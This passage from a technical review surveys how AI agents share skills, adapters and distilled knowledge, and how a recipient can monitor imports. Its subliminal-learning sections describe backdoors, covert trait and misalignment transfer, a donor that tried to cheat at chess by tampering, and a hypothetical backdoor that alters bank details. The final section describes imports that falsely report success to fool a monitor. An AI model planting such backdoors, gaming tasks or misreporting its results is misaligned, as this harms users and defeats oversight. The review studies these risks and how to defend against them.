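Much of the gap probably comes from selection. Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and they took their skills from the top quarter of a quality ranking. Their average therefore shows how much a good skill can add on tasks where skills make a difference. Han and colleagues started from the skills and kept the requirements whether or not a skill affected the results, so their average is closer to what a typical public skill contributes to the work it is meant to cover.

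The benchmarks differ in other ways. Software engineering is one of the fields where SkillsBench found the least benefit. Without skills, agents passed three-quarters of the checks in SWE-Skills-Bench and a third of the tasks in SkillsBench. SWE-Skills-Bench also gives partial credit and tests one skill at a time, while a task in SkillsBench may come with several. Han and colleagues loaded each skill by command in SWE-Skills-Bench, so the smaller improvement there can't be due to agents failing to notice the skill.

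Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) partly isolate the quality of the skill in a later study, *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*. They took the 23 SkillsBench tasks that come with a single skill and replaced each skill with the one that a search ranked most relevant among 37,596 public skills. The figures are pass rates in percent.

| Configuration | No skill | Benchmark's own skill | Top-ranked public skill |
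|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with Codex | 36.2 | 49.3 | 42.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash with OpenClaw | 29.0 | 44.9 | 40.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B with OpenCode | 17.4 | 18.8 | 14.5 |

On the same tasks, the public skill performed worse than the benchmark's own skill in every configuration, and Qwen3.5-27B did worse with it than with no skill at all. A company that searches a registry (a library of shared skills) should expect results like those in the last column.

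Relevance was a poor guide because a skill can match a task's topic without covering its steps. One task involved laboratory results in mixed, unlabelled units. The top-ranked skill converted medical units, but only if the agent already knew which unit it was starting from, and working that out was the hard part. Cheng and colleagues therefore had a model list the operations each task required and judge whether a skill supported each one fully, supported it partly or conflicted with the task's instructions. They ranked the skills by

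**match = (full + 0.5 × partial − conflicting) ÷ number of operations**

Choosing by this score raised the pass rate of the top-ranked skill by 4.3 points in two configurations and 5.8 in the third. Each configuration had 69 runs, so the gain was three or four more successes, and the method is promising but hardly proven. The invoice company could do something similar by hand if it listed the steps it needs and looked for each one in the skill.

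### When a different model reads the skill

Cheng and colleagues also ran all 87 tasks with the benchmark's own skills in nine configurations. The skills raised average performance in every configuration, by 4.6 to 19.5 points, in line with SkillsBench. But on 32 of the tasks, the same skills helped some configurations and hurt others. Some of these reversals must be luck, since a single run out of three could change whether the skills appeared to help or hurt.

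The result on an exam-scheduling task seems to be more than luck. The skills favoured integer programming, an exact but demanding method. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed all three runs without the skills and ran out of time in all three with them. In one of the runs that timed out, it set up the problem wrongly and spent its remaining time debugging. GPT-5.5, in the same harness, passed every run with the skills. When its solver failed in one run, it switched to a quicker approximate method that the task also allowed.

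A model can write a skill that it is unable to follow. Tang and colleagues had the small model Qwen-3.5-4B evolve a skill for answering questions about long documents. The skill lowered the model's own score from 30.2% to 28.5%, but it raised the score of the larger Qwen-3.6-27B from 42.1% to 52.9%, nearly as high as with a skill evolved from the larger model's own attempts. The advice on searching was sound, but the small model lost track of it amid the long documents and went back to its usual way of reading. Finding a good procedure and carrying it out are separate abilities, so a donor's own results can understate the value of its skill to another agent.

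They can also overstate it. The next table shows scores in percent on spreadsheet tasks when Tang and colleagues exchanged skills between models.

| Recipient | No skill | Skills from Qwen-3.5-4B | Skills from Qwen-3.6-27B | Skills from Gemini-3.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 14.6 | 21.1 | 33.0 | 23.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 24.3 | 25.0 | 50.5 | 48.8 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 40.8 | 40.6 | 81.7 | 76.0 |
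| Gemma-4-31B | 48.3 | 37.1 | 72.0 | 68.8 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 50.5 | 18.1 | 63.4 | 76.6 |

The small model's skills helped the small model itself, made almost no difference to the next two and harmed the two that were best at the tasks unaided. This is *negative transfer*, an import that makes the recipient perform worse. The small model had learned workarounds for its own weaknesses, such as writing Python commands on a single line. These rules stopped Gemini-3.5-Flash from writing the complete scripts it would normally write. The skills also split diagnosis into many small steps, so it could run out of actions before finishing. Skills from the two stronger donors helped every recipient, and with either donor's skills Qwen-3.5-9B did much better than the 33.6% it reached with its own.

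A strong performer is not always a good donor, though. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 was the best of six models at spreadsheets without help. But the skills it extracted from its own and other agents' attempts gave the smallest average lift of any extractor, 1.7 points. The much lighter Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite gave the largest, 5.9 points. A quarter of the 150 combinations of extractor, recipient and field had negative lift, even though each skill came from the recipient's own past attempts.

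To test how much a skill's effect depends on the model that receives it, Huang and colleagues gave two spreadsheet skills to all six models. The same extractor wrote both skills, one from GPT-5.4's attempts and the other from those of Qwen3.5-9B, the weakest of the six. The skill from GPT-5.4's attempts helped every recipient, with gains ranging from 1.8 to 9.5 points. The skill from Qwen3.5-9B's attempts helped some recipients and harmed others, and it lowered GPT-5.4's score by 2.0 points. This fits the uneven results that Liu and Wu found when two models exchanged libraries.

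How much a skill helps depends on the harness as well as the model. In SkillsBench, Claude Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points from skills in Claude Code and 11.1 in OpenHands. Han and colleagues ran Kimi-K2.6 in two harnesses, and 40 of the 98 skills appeared to help in one and hurt in the other. They ran each requirement only once per condition, so much of that disagreement could be noise.

Their Vitest skill shows more clearly why lift depends on the recipient. In one configuration, the agent without the skill installed the testing software on only four of ten requirements and submitted untested code for the rest. With the skill, it installed the software every time, and its score rose by 41.3 points. Agents in the other three configurations already installed it on nine or ten of the requirements, so they had little to gain. A skill's lift depends on what the agent would have done without it,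 which a donor can't know for someone else's agent.

### Why reading the skill isn't enough

A skill is plain text, but a recipient may not be able to tell how well it will work by reading it. Huang and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 pairs of skills for the same model and field and asked which would work better. It chose correctly 46.4% of the time, no better than chance. On pairs where the true difference was at least 5 points, it was right only 15.8% of the time, so the skill it preferred was usually the worse one. Rewriting a skill as a numbered list, a checklist or continuous prose had no significant effect on results.

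The team then compared good and bad skills and found three features associated with higher lift: explaining how particular failures happen, giving specific actions, and listing risky actions to avoid. When GPT-5.4 judged skills by these criteria, its accuracy rose to 73.8%. That figure is probably inflated, because the researchers had derived the criteria from the same set of comparisons. The stronger evidence is that giving the criteria to models writing new skills improved results in all nine combinations tested, by an average of 1.55 points.

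Reading can still reveal a conflict of objectives, as it did with the curiosity formula. Anyone at the invoice company can see that "don't look up past payments" is unacceptable, even without knowing how much time it saves.

### When the recipient does a different job

A skill can also fail because the recipient uses it for different work. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 382 workplace tasks from six professions. They evolved two versions of a skill for handling PDF files, one on project managers' tasks and the other on data scientists' tasks. Each version raised scores in its own profession, by 11.7 points for project managers and 6.2 for data scientists, but lowered them in the other profession by 4.8 to 7.5 points. The researchers explain that project managers extract text from PDFs for executive summaries, while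 data scientists extract data for analysis, so procedures that suit one job hinder the other.

The experiment covers a single skill and two professions, so the size of the loss may not carry over to others. But Wang and colleagues found something similar with a spreadsheet skill written by Anthropic's experts. The skill raised Gemma4-31B's score on finance tasks from 34.8% to 49.9%, but lowered its scores from 42.3% to 36.2% in human resources and from 39.3% to 31.8% in real estate. Qwen3.6-27B improved in all three fields with the same skill, so the harm depended on the model as well as the field.

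Broader experience can make a skill less specialised. Belikova and colleagues report that skills evolved from several models' attempts reached 73.1% in tests across models, compared with 36.0% to 59.4% for skills evolved from any single model's attempts. But broader experience does not reliably help. They tested five systems for evolving skills, and switching from narrow to diverse experience raised one system's gain on new tasks from −1.4 to +18.0 points but lowered another's from −2.7 to −3.9.

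### Same measure, different goals

Most of these studies score the donor and the recipient by the same measure. Tang and colleagues marked every model's spreadsheets against the same correct answers, and Huang and colleagues used one set of tests per field. When Gemini-3.5-Flash fell from 50.5% to 18.1%, it was failing at the same task the donor had been trying to do. These experiments test compatibility, meaning whether a skill that raises one agent's score also raises another's on the same measure. They can't show what happens when the two agents have different goals. An invoice skill that is fast because it omits the check for duplicate payments could easily pass such a study, since it would make the recipient's agent fast too.

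The experiment with two professions comes closer, since a good result for a project manager differs from a good result for a data scientist. But both versions of the skill evolved toward passing tests of correct work. Neither donor had a reason to sacrifice something the other cared about.

Han and colleagues recorded a small conflict between a skill and its user's wishes. A task told the agent to put four files in a folder named "ci". The skill had a template for almost exactly the right kind of file, but put it in a different folder. Without the skill, Claude Haiku 4.5 put the files where the task said and passed all 16 checks. With the skill, it used the template's folder and failed 14 of them. The same thing happened on two other tasks with this skill. Of the 118 cases in which a skill lowered an agent's score by at least 50 points, 39 involved missing or misplaced files. The instruction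 about the folder was explicit and in the agent's context, so a recipient can't assume that it will follow its own instructions over those it imports.

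## Passing on weights, and the traits that come with them

Unlike a written skill, learned weights affect every input they process, and nobody can check them for conflicting objectives just by reading them. They also work with far fewer recipients than a text file does.

### Adapters

Retraining a whole language model for each job is expensive. *Low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, leaves a layer's original weights *W* fixed and trains two much smaller tables of numbers, *A* and *B*. The layer then uses

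**W′ = W + BA**

Most software also multiplies *BA* by a constant. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives typical sizes. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16,777,216 weights. At a rank of 8, *A* condenses the inputs into 8 numbers, and *B* expands those into a correction to the outputs. The adapter therefore has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 weights, about 0.4% of the layer. *LoRA* (2021), the method's original paper, reports 10,000 times fewer weights to train for the language model GPT-3.

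An adapter works properly only on the base model it was made for. *GRAFT* (Dinh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains why with two closely related models, Qwen2.5, which reads text, and Qwen2.5-VL, which also reads images. An adapter made for Qwen2.5 fits into Qwen2.5-VL, but further training has changed the signals inside Qwen2.5-VL, so the adapter receives unfamiliar inputs and applies the wrong correction. Some models cannot take another model's adapter at all. For example, adapters for the image generator Stable Diffusion XL do not work on a compressed version of it (*Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models*, 2025).

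Dinh and colleagues partly solve this. They feed the same text to both models, record the signals entering each layer, and calculate the table that best converts the new model's signals into the old one's. They put this table in front of the adapter and train the adapter further on the recipient's task. On most of the tasks they tried, this worked better than starting from a random adapter. They had picked tasks for which their library already held a related adapter, so other recipients may gain less. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) proposes converting adapters between model families with no further training. Without a conversion that works, an invoice company that replaces its base model has to retrain or discard its imported adapters, and it may not have the donor's data for retraining.

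### Adding weight differences

A donor can also share the difference between a model's weights before and after training, which *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) calls a task vector, *τ*. A recipient with weights *θ* and the same architecture adds it, scaled by a number *λ*:

**new weights = θ + λτ**

Adding several task vectors can produce one model that handles several tasks, and subtracting one can remove a behaviour. This arithmetic makes most sense when the networks started from the same pretrained model, because otherwise weights at the same position can have unrelated functions.

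Even when donors share a base model, their changes can interfere. Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the base model. One donor's training on scanned invoices raises it to 0.70, and another's training on French invoices lowers it to 0.40. Adding both differences to the base gives 0.60, a value that neither donor tested. Ideally, a merged model would do each job as well as a model trained for that job alone, but *Escaping Optimization Stagnation* (2025) says that current ways of combining task vectors have not reached their full potential.

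### Agents that exchange masks

Agents can also find and request learned components themselves. In *Sharing Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Knowledge via Modulating Masks* (Nath, Peridis and colleagues, 2023), every agent had the same network of fixed random weights. For each task, an agent learned a *mask*, which is a score for every weight. Weights with positive scores stayed on, and the rest were treated as zero. A mask that records only "on" or "off" takes 1/32 of the space of a network stored at 32 bits per weight, but the experiments sent the full scores so that recipients could continue training.

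An agent starting a task sent its peers the task's ID and its own recent score. Peers replied if they had met the task before and scored at least 10% higher. The agent then requested the mask from the highest-scoring peer and trained it further. On a set of 16 tasks, groups of 4 and 12 agents took an early lead over a lone agent. The lead peaked at roughly 4 and 12 times the lone agent's score, respectively, and shrank as the lone agent caught up. The system also worked well with bad connections. At the highest rate of dropped connections short of total failure, queries per agent fell from 2,706 to 136, but the number of masks transferred fell only from 28.4 to 15.9.

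That system relied on an outside authority to label the tasks. *Policy Search, Retrieval, and Composition via Task Similarity in Collaborative Agentic Systems* (Nath, Peridis and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor, MOSAIC, whose agents compare tasks themselves. Each agent summarises 128 recent steps as a list of numbers. It requests masks from peers with similar lists and higher scores, then learns how much weight to give each mask. On 28 navigation tasks, the agents reached a total score of 26.0, compared with 9.6 for agents that learned alone. The lone agents failed on 18 tasks on average, and the communicating agents on 2.

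Comparing scores is a rough filter, because each agent earned its score on its own task. The training that follows is a better safeguard, since it uses the recipient's own reward and can reduce the weight of an unhelpful mask. Both systems need an identical frozen network in every agent. For agents with different networks, the 2023 paper suggests distillation.

### Learning from a donor's outputs

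In *distillation*, a donor responds to many prompts, and a recipient adjusts its weights to make the same responses more likely. The donor may also share the probability it gave to each possible next token, which conveys more than the chosen token alone. The donor doesn't share its weights, so the two networks can have different designs. The recipient can also inspect the data before training and remove everything objectionable, which might seem enough to keep out the donor's unwanted traits.

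Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that this can fail. They gave a donor model a trait through instructions or training, then had it produce number sequences, computer code or step-by-step reasoning unrelated to the trait. In the best-known version, a model instructed to love owls continued lists of numbers. The team kept only the responses that consisted entirely of correctly formatted numbers, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. They also trained a control on numbers from a model without the instructions. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy trained on the owl model's numbers tended to choose owls. The team reported that misaligned behaviour could pass in the same way.

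Other researchers have reproduced the effect. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, collected 30,000 responses from each donor, filtered them and kept 10,000. One donor's instructions named Donald Trump as its favourite politician. The model Qwen2.5-7B mentioned Trump in about 0.06% of answers after training on ordinary numbers and in about 78% after training on this donor's numbers. A simple classifier could barely distinguish a donor's number sequences from ordinary ones, scoring 0.53, where 0.50 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

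The effect was uneven, however. Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers from donors that favoured those animals. Another model, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect for any trait.

### Why the starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if donor and recipient start from the same weights, one small enough training step on any of the donor's outputs moves the recipient's weights toward the donor's. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) summarise the theorem in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*.

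The reason is easiest to see when training reduces the squared error. Let *d* be the small change that training made to the donor's weights, and *J* a table of how much each output changes with each weight. The donor's outputs then differ from the recipient's by about *Jd*. A training step of size *η* changes the recipient's weights by about *ηJᵀJd*, and the overlap between this change and the donor's is

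**d · (ηJᵀJd) = η|Jd|²**

A square is never negative, so the step cannot move the recipient away from the donor. It moves the recipient closer whenever the donor's change affects the donor's outputs on these inputs at all, whatever the inputs are about. If the two models were built from different base models, their weights don't correspond, so the argument fails.

The theorem covers one small training step, while real training takes hundreds or more. It also assumes that the donor's weights have changed, but in most of the animal experiments the donor had only received instructions. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) explain that the instructions shift the donor's internal signals in a roughly constant direction, and training on the donor's numbers produces a similar shift in the recipient. When they removed this direction from the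 donor's signals as it wrote the numbers, nearly all of the effect disappeared. Different models represent the same concept in different directions, which would explain why the effect rarely passes between them.

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether an ability, rather than a preference, would transfer between different base models. They trained a Qwen model to count letters, then trained Nemotron-3-Nano on the Qwen model's answers to unrelated instructions. Nemotron counted correctly 9.5% of the time, compared with 9.3% for a control. Direct training raised its score to 80.9%, so it was capable of learning the task.

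Using a different base model gives only partial protection. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports weak transfer between different base models. Traits pass between models more readily when the donor answers ordinary questions. Feng and colleagues favour the explanation that those answers keep faint references to the trait, which people and models can often spot. Someone can also plant a trait without generating any text, by selecting the examples in an existing dataset that best fit it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) reports that the effects of such selections carry over to other models.

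### What else can pass through unrelated data

Dubiński and colleagues also looked for more complex traits in recipients that shared a base model with the donor. For letter counting, the recipient trained on 11,000 answers to everyday instructions, after the team removed any that mentioned counting or spelling. For the other two traits in the table, it trained only on number sequences. A model could win the chess game only by tampering with it.

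| What the donor did | Donor | Recipient | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted letters correctly | 95.2% | 59.8% | 27.3% before training |
| Answered in French if the prompt contained a female name | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0.0% with a male name |
| Tried to cheat at chess | nearly 100% | 58.3% | 10.9% before training |

The letter-counting result shows that weights can encode abilities that are hard to convey in a written skill. The best written instruction the team tried raised the untrained model's accuracy to only 29.8%.

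The rule about French is a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs chosen by whoever planted it. The recipient learned part of this rule from data that contained neither names nor French. A donor that processes invoices and changes one supplier's bank details every December might pass on that rule in the same way, though nobody has shown this for a rule so specific.

The conditions favoured transfer. For French and chess, the main results used the donor's probabilities for 32 possible next tokens. A recipient trained only on the chosen tokens needed 4.5 million sequences instead of 90,000, and answered in French after at most 17.0% of the female names. The team also strengthened the letter-counting and French results by limiting the adapters to certain layers, which is not standard practice.

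### How training choices change the risk

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. Their donor was instructed to love wolves. Training on its numbers raised the share of answers naming wolves from 8.9% to 50.4% when the test used the same system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) as the training. When the test used no system prompt, the share was only 12.9%. A company that tested its retrained agent without the usual system prompt could therefore miss the trait.

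Nief and colleagues also found that medium-rank adapters transferred preferences best, and that training all the weights didn't transfer them. Feng and colleagues dispute this. Nief and colleagues used the same learning rate (how much weights change at each step) for every rank. When Feng and colleagues tuned it separately for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred most. After training on 25,800 sequences from a donor that preferred cats, a recipient with a rank-1 adapter named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for one that trained all its weights. With 500,000 sequences, training all the weights also transferred the preference strongly. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) also found that the effect doesn't require adapters.

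Feng and colleagues mostly report the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer, so their figures show what can happen more than what usually happens. Recipients might choose small adapters to save resources, or penalties that hold a model near its original weights as a precaution, but both increased the transfer of hidden preferences. Using less data reduces the risk. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations usually rely on tens of thousands of examples.

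### Searching for a trait nobody has named

A recipient that suspects a particular trait can test for it directly. Traits that nobody has thought of are harder to find, and researchers have looked for them in both the training data and the weights.

Hu and colleagues search the data for the donor's instructions. Their method, SALVE, puts a block of adjustable numbers where the system prompt would go and tunes them until the model predicts the training data well. It then asks the model to repeat its system prompt in words and keeps the sentences that best predict the data. In 18 of 20 runs on number sequences, the recovered text named the right animal. One prompt, recovered from a cat-loving donor's numbers, included the phrase "a profound love for cats". Seven other search methods that did not ask the model to put its tuned prompt into words never named the animal. SALVE also recovered traits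 from data that had not changed the recipient. But the method relies on the assumption that a prompt could have produced the data, so it may not work for an ability like letter counting.

Egan and colleagues search the weights instead. Their method trains the same base model separately on several datasets from one donor and compares the resulting weight changes. A trait should contribute about the same amount each time, while the skills needed for each task should vary. The method therefore favours directions with a high value of

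**average contribution ÷ variance of the contributions**

Suppose a trait contributes 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 on three datasets, and a skill contributes 1, 3 and 8. The skill has the larger average, 4 against 1, but the ratio of average to variance is 150 for the trait and about 0.5 for the skill.

The team tested this with ten kinds of data, using nine to find the direction and then removing it from the model trained on the tenth. This removed the animal preference in every task without harming performance. Pushing the model hard along the same direction made it mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, which would let an inspector identify the trait without knowing it beforehand. However, the recipient needs several varied datasets from the same donor, and the method always returns some direction, even when there is no trait to find. The team used one model and one adapter size, and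 did not test backdoors.

A recipient that has only the weights can try to make the model describe them. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, made 4,760 adapters, each of which caused a model to bring up a particular topic, such as basketball, when a message began with a secret code. They used 4,660 to train another adapter, an interpreter that makes a modified model state what topic it was trained on. They tested the interpreter on the remaining 100 without giving it the codes. A judge model rated the answers for one Qwen model at an average of 4.76 out of 5, compared with 1.21 for asking the model directly and 1.38 for guessing from its answers to 20 other questions. The interpreter still scored 4.66 when the secret code was an invisible character that did not appear in its training data.

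The topic interpreter did much worse on other kinds of change. On adapters trained on news stories, it scored 1.25, while one trained for that purpose scored 4.22. A company would therefore need many labelled examples of the kind of behaviour it feared, all made with its own base model. Goel and colleagues also trained interpreters to name the secret code instead of the topic, but these interpreters got 0 out of 100 right on each of five models. Even with a well-trained interpreter, the invoice company might learn that an adapter changes bank details, but not which supplier or date triggers the change.

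## What a recipient must be able to observe

A recipient may not know what an import will do, even after reading the skill or examining the weights. It can instead watch the results and change course when they are bad, without knowing how the import works. Goldreich, Juba and Sudan (2011), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication*, worked out when this approach succeeds. They studied computers that must work together without a common language, such as a laptop and an unfamiliar printer. Their theory allows the other party to be any program that receives and sends messages, so it can be extended to imported procedures, though they did not discuss that case.

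### The user, the server and the referee

Sudan, in *Communication Amid Uncertainty*, gives the example of a visitor to a city where nobody speaks the visitor's language. The visitor asks a resident for directions and tries one interpretation of the answer after another until one leads to the right place. The visitor can do this without learning the language, but must be able to recognise the destination. Otherwise the visitor couldn't tell whether an interpretation was right.

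In the theory, the visitor is the *user*, the resident is the *server* and everything else is the *world*. The *referee* is a rule for judging, from how the world has changed, whether the user has achieved its goal. The user knows that the server belongs to some class, such as printers that accept different formats, but not which member of the class it is. A server is *helpful* if at least one possible user could achieve the goal with it.

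For the invoice company, the user is the company's own software, the server is the imported procedure, and the world includes the suppliers and the bank. The referee's rule is that the right supplier receives the right sum exactly once. The company can vary how it uses the import by changing the input format, adjusting settings or adding its own checks.

The company can't run the referee as a program, because the referee judges by what really happened to the money, while the company sees only records such as bank statements. *Universal Semantic Communication II* (Juba and Sudan, 2008), which presents an earlier version of the theory, makes a similar distinction between an agent's real goal and the effects it can observe. In this theory the agent has to judge its own success, whereas in some other theories of agents the environment gives it a score.

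Much of the theory concerns endless work divided into separate sessions, such as processing one invoice after another. The work counts as successful if only a finite number of sessions fail. A company could misdirect a million payments and still meet this standard by getting every later payment right, so a recipient also needs a limit on the number of errors.

### Safety and viability

The user needs a positive or negative signal that it can compute from what it sees. Goldreich and colleagues call this *sensing*. The signal is *safe* if it keeps turning negative for as long as the user is failing. It is *viable* if some way of using the server eventually keeps the signal positive. An always-positive signal is viable but unsafe, as Juba points out in *Compatibility among Diversity* (2013), and an always-negative one is safe but not viable.

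With an unsafe signal, the user can keep a bad strategy forever. Suppose the company treats a payment as correct whenever the bank accepts it. Banks accept duplicate payments too, so the company would never discover that the import had stopped checking for them. With a signal that isn't viable, the user abandons good strategies as well as bad ones. If the company counted any supplier complaint as a failure, it would reject even a perfect import, because some supplier always complains.

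A monthly bank statement could meet both conditions, but the company might make a month of bad payments before it noticed. A stronger version of the conditions requires a lasting failure to show up within *B* steps and, with the right strategy, false alarms to stop within *B* steps.

### Try, watch and switch

With a suitable signal, the user can follow what Goldreich and colleagues call a universal strategy. The user lists the possible ways of using the server, starts with the first, and moves to the next as soon as the signal is negative. After each switch, the user ignores negative signals for a grace period, because they may still reflect an earlier attempt.

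Suppose the fourth entry is the first that works. Safety ensures that the user doesn't stay with any of the first three, so it reaches the fourth. Viability ensures that the signal then stays positive after the grace period, so the user never leaves and the number of failures is finite. This argument requires the fourth entry to work whatever state the first three left behind, and the signal to be safe for every server in the class, since the user doesn't know which one it has. If the right entry can still produce false alarms, the user tries the entries in the order 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3 and so on, so that each gets further chances.

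In the simplest printer example, one printer prints each bit as it arrives and another swaps 0 and 1. Without feedback, no single strategy works for both. If the user finds out whether the last bit printed correctly, it can start with one convention and switch after a failure.

The same method works with more formats. Suppose a printer accepts only one of five formats and the user prints one page at a time. The next table shows how many pages are spoiled when the user checks each page immediately, and when the report on each page arrives nine pages late.

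| Position of the right format on the list | Spoiled pages, immediate check | Spoiled pages, late reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 |
| 4 | 3 | 30 |
| 5 | 4 | 40 |

With late reports, the user has spoiled ten pages by the time it learns about the first. After switching, it has to ignore the next nine reports, which describe pages in the old format. More generally, let *Bⱼ* be the limit on delay for entry *j*. If the signal meets the stronger conditions without exception and entry *i* works, the expected number of errors is at most

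**4 × (B₁ + B₂ + … + Bᵢ₋₁) + 2 × Bᵢ**

For the fourth format with late reports, each *B* is 10 and the limit is 140 pages. The actual number is 30, so the limit is loose, but it shows how a long list and a slow signal both add to the damage.

The user should first try the entry most likely to work, since a correct guess avoids having to try the others. For the company, that entry would usually be the use the donor recommends. The list can also include working without the import. If no entry works, the user keeps switching forever, so the company needs a fallback it already trusts.

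### Why the search can be expensive

The number of errors can rise in proportion to the length of the list, and the list can be enormous. Suppose a server ignores every message that doesn't start with a secret string of *ℓ* bits, and every ignored message counts as an error. For a random string, the chance of finding it within *m* attempts is at most *m*/2^ℓ. After 2^(ℓ−1) attempts, the user has still failed with a probability of at least one half. The expected number of errors is therefore at least

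**½ × 2^(ℓ−1) = 2^(ℓ−2)**

For a string of 20 bits, that is 262,144 errors. If the referee can postpone some of its verdicts, the minimum that Goldreich and colleagues proved is lower, at 2^((ℓ−3)/2), but it still grows exponentially. No strategy can make fewer errors than these minimums with every server of this kind. Goldreich and colleagues present their universal strategy as proof that success is possible, and advise against using it in practice.

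An import with 20 undocumented yes-or-no settings could pose the same problem, because it might do nothing useful until all of them were right. If documentation states the settings, the company doesn't have to search for them, and it can check the result with its own signal even if it doesn't trust the documentation.

Shared expectations can also shorten the search. *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs* (Juba and Sudan, 2011) assumes that the server's designer expects certain kinds of users, and that the user has its own idea of which ways of communicating are natural. Suppose a strategy drawn at random from the designer's expectations has an 80% chance of working quickly. If the designer and the user never differ by more than 30 percentage points on the probability of any event, a strategy drawn from the user's expectations has at least a 50% chance of doing so. The user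 will then need no more than about two attempts on average, however many strategies exist.

It is hard to find a server that suits such a broad population. Juba wrote in 2013 that nobody knew how to design one for natural populations of users and non-trivial goals. Language models may now come closer, because they learn similar conventions from similar text. But the skills that helped one model and harmed another show that a donor can still write skills that don't suit some recipients.

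When the rule for using the server is simple, the user can learn from its mistakes instead of trying every rule. In *Semantic Communication for Simple Goals is Equivalent to On-line Learning*, Juba and Vempala (2011) studied sessions that last one round, with a prompt and reliable signal. They proved that finding a strategy is then equivalent to on-line learning, in which a program predicts an unknown rule and tries to limit its mistakes. One such rule adds up weighted inputs and acts if the total reaches a threshold. With ten inputs, and whole-number weights and threshold from −511 to 511, there are about 10^33 such rules. Each mistake lets the learner rule out a great many of them, so the number of mistakes grows only polynomially with the number of inputs and the number of bits per weight.

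A more informative signal helps with harder rules. Suppose the user must answer each message of *n* bits with another *n* bits, and each bit of the right answer depends on whether a certain set of the message's bits contains an odd number of ones. With only a positive or negative signal, the user makes at least (2^n − 1)/2 mistakes in the worst case. If the signal also identifies one wrong bit after each mistake, the user can learn the rule with at most *n*² mistakes. For 20 bits, that means at most 400 mistakes instead of more than 524,000. Similarly, the invoice company would learn much more from a signal that identified the wrong amount or account number than from one that only reported a bad payment.

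Sometimes the designer has to create the signal. *Reliable end-user communication under a changing packet network protocol* (Juba, 2011) presents a way for devices to keep communicating after a network changes the format of its packets, the small units that carry its data. The internet's basic protocol doesn't confirm that a packet arrived or that the receiving device decoded it correctly. Juba's later overview explains how to add acknowledgements and a tag that the devices compute with a shared key. An incorrect decoding almost never produces a matching tag, so the device can tell when it has found the right format. The method assumes that a short program can convert the old format into the new one, so there are far fewer possibilities to search.

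These methods remained largely theoretical. Juba thought it too early to expect acceptable performance or to run extensive experiments. The survey *Semantic Communications for Future Internet* (2022) credits the theory with laying a foundation for later work, but similarly finds that it can guide the design of only very simple systems, such as a server communicating with a printer. An importer can still use the theory to find out what it needs to observe, even if it searches for a good strategy in another way.

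### When mistakes are final

The universal strategy learns from failures, so it needs a goal that the user can still reach after failing. *Brief Announcement* (Goldreich, Juba and Sudan, 2011), a short version of the theory, uses "forgiving" goals, meaning that whatever has happened so far, some continuation leads to success. Eventually paying every new invoice correctly is a forgiving goal, but never losing $5,000 is not, because a single such loss puts the goal permanently out of reach. For a goal like that, the user needs a signal before the money is gone.

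The company can sometimes make mistakes easier to recover from by changing what the import is allowed to do. If the import only proposes payments and the company's own software checks them before releasing the money, a mistake produces a bad proposal that the company can reject. The check still has to be safe, but the company no longer has to undo a payment.

Practice also helps. Goldreich and colleagues consider a user that can restart the server and set it practice tasks alongside the real work, beginning with the smallest. If a strategy fails, some finite set of tasks will expose it, and the user may find a small one before the failure causes many real errors. Under their conditions, practice takes up no more than a fixed fraction of the time, and the number of errors doesn't depend on how large the real tasks become. The proof requires the server to behave the same way during practice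 as during real work, which a recipient can't take for granted.

A one-shot task, such as a single large payment, is stricter still, because the user must eventually stop and must have succeeded when it does. If it can reliably stop only after succeeding, its decision to stop is a safe and viable signal. Sensing is therefore necessary as well as sufficient for these tasks. The user can divide its time among many strategies, instead of staying with one until it fails, and stop when the signal turns positive. This works only if failed attempts don't make success impossible.

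Ongoing work can sometimes succeed without any feedback. Goldreich and colleagues describe a task where a server must deliver a particular message at least once per session, and extra messages do no harm. The user tries one strategy in the first session, the first two in the second, and adds another each session. If the fourth strategy always works, every session from the fourth onward succeeds, though the user never learns which strategy was responsible. The invoice company couldn't do this, because trying several ways to pay an invoice could pay it more than once.

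### A signal the import cannot falsify

An import that writes its own success report can report success after every failure. Considering only helpful imports doesn't avoid this problem, because Goldreich and colleagues proved that a signal that gives prompt warning with every helpful import must do so with every import, including malicious ones. Suppose a malicious import can fool the company's signal. Someone could build a second import that behaves identically, except that it does the job honestly when a message starts with a certain long prefix. The second import is helpful because a user that sends the prefix will succeed, but the company doesn't send it, so the second import fools the signal too.

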